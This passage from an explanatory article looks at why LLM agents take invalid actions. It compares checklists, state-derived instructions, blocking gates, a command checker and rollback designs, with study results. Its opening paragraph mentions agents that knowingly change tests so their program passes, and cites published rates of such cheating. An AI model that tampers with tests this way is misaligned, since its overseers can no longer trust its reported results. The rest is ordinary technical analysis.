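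Taking an invalid action by mistake also differs from knowingly breaking a rule. An agent that deletes the wrong file because it has lost track of which folder it is in resembles a player with an outdated picture of the board. An agent that has read an instruction not to change the tests, and changes them so that its program passes, may have tracked the state correctly and understood the rule. The security company Gray Swan publishes rates of cheating by agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), and they differ greatly between models. A low illegal-move rate does not show that a model will avoid such cheating. Correcting an agent's picture of the state should prevent mistakes like deleting the wrong file, but not deliberate rule-breaking.

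### Rereading, records and rule checkers

The simplest remedy is for the agent to look again before acting, but if it doesn't realise that it should, the harness may have to do it. *Experience Rot* cites an experiment in which agents rarely used helpful information they came across in their environment. When the same information was in the task prompt, their success rate rose from 56% to 76%.

An agent can also use a record kept outside the model. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared several ways of using one in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* A simulated user led an agent through a ten-step project over 44 turns, asking for steps out of order, cancelling one, and mentioning finished steps again without wanting them repeated. A project counted as a success only if the agent carried out every step correctly. Each figure in the table comes from 128 projects.

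| What the agent receives | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist at every turn | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| An instruction derived from the state | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that blocks invalid steps | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Giving the model a checklist to read helped surprisingly little. In one project, the larger model correctly wrote that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. A checklist that the model kept itself worked better, with a 70% success rate, even though nobody checked it for errors. Writing the state down may influence a model's behaviour more than reading it does.

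The gate's scores are little evidence of what the models can do, because a program with no memory that carried out every request scored 99% behind the same gate. As with a chess harness that supplies the legal moves, success shows that the combined system works, but not that the model tracks anything. The gate's lead over instructions alone also depends partly on the scoring. For the larger model, the lead was not statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues stopped counting a step's code as an action if the model had only quoted it in a refusal.

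How well a gate works depends on the accuracy of its record and on how it interprets requests. When the researchers introduced an average of about 0.8 errors per project into the record, success fell from 98% to 72%. When another model reworded the user's requests, the system still matched about 98% of them to the right step, but success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%, because a single wrong match can spoil a project. On a benchmark where the agent has to recognise from free text when to act, the smaller model did worse with a strict gate (55%) than with the conversation alone (63%). A gate built from an airline's policy raised the larger model's success from 39% to 54% but made no difference to the smaller one, which rarely attempted forbidden changes.

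For coding agents, Shan and colleagues built a checker that needs no written procedure. It parses each proposed command, lists the command's assumptions, such as that a file exists, and checks them against the live workspace. If a check is inconclusive, it lets the command through. 94% of its warnings were correct, and its overall score implies that it caught about 72% of invalid calls. After its warnings, agents corrected at least 95% of their invalid calls.

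In 79 live tasks, the checker cut running time by 16% and token use by 12%, but the share of tasks solved stayed about the same. Most of the calls it blocked would have failed anyway and returned an error message. It cannot block an edit that is valid but based on an outdated idea of what the program does.

A system can try to undo the damage from such errors. *Planarian* (2026) is a design for saving an agent's environment at intervals and restoring an earlier version after a mistake. Someone still has to notice the mistake, and the agent's text has to go back to the same point, or it will describe changes that no longer exist. Restoring the environment also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email that has already reached a customer.
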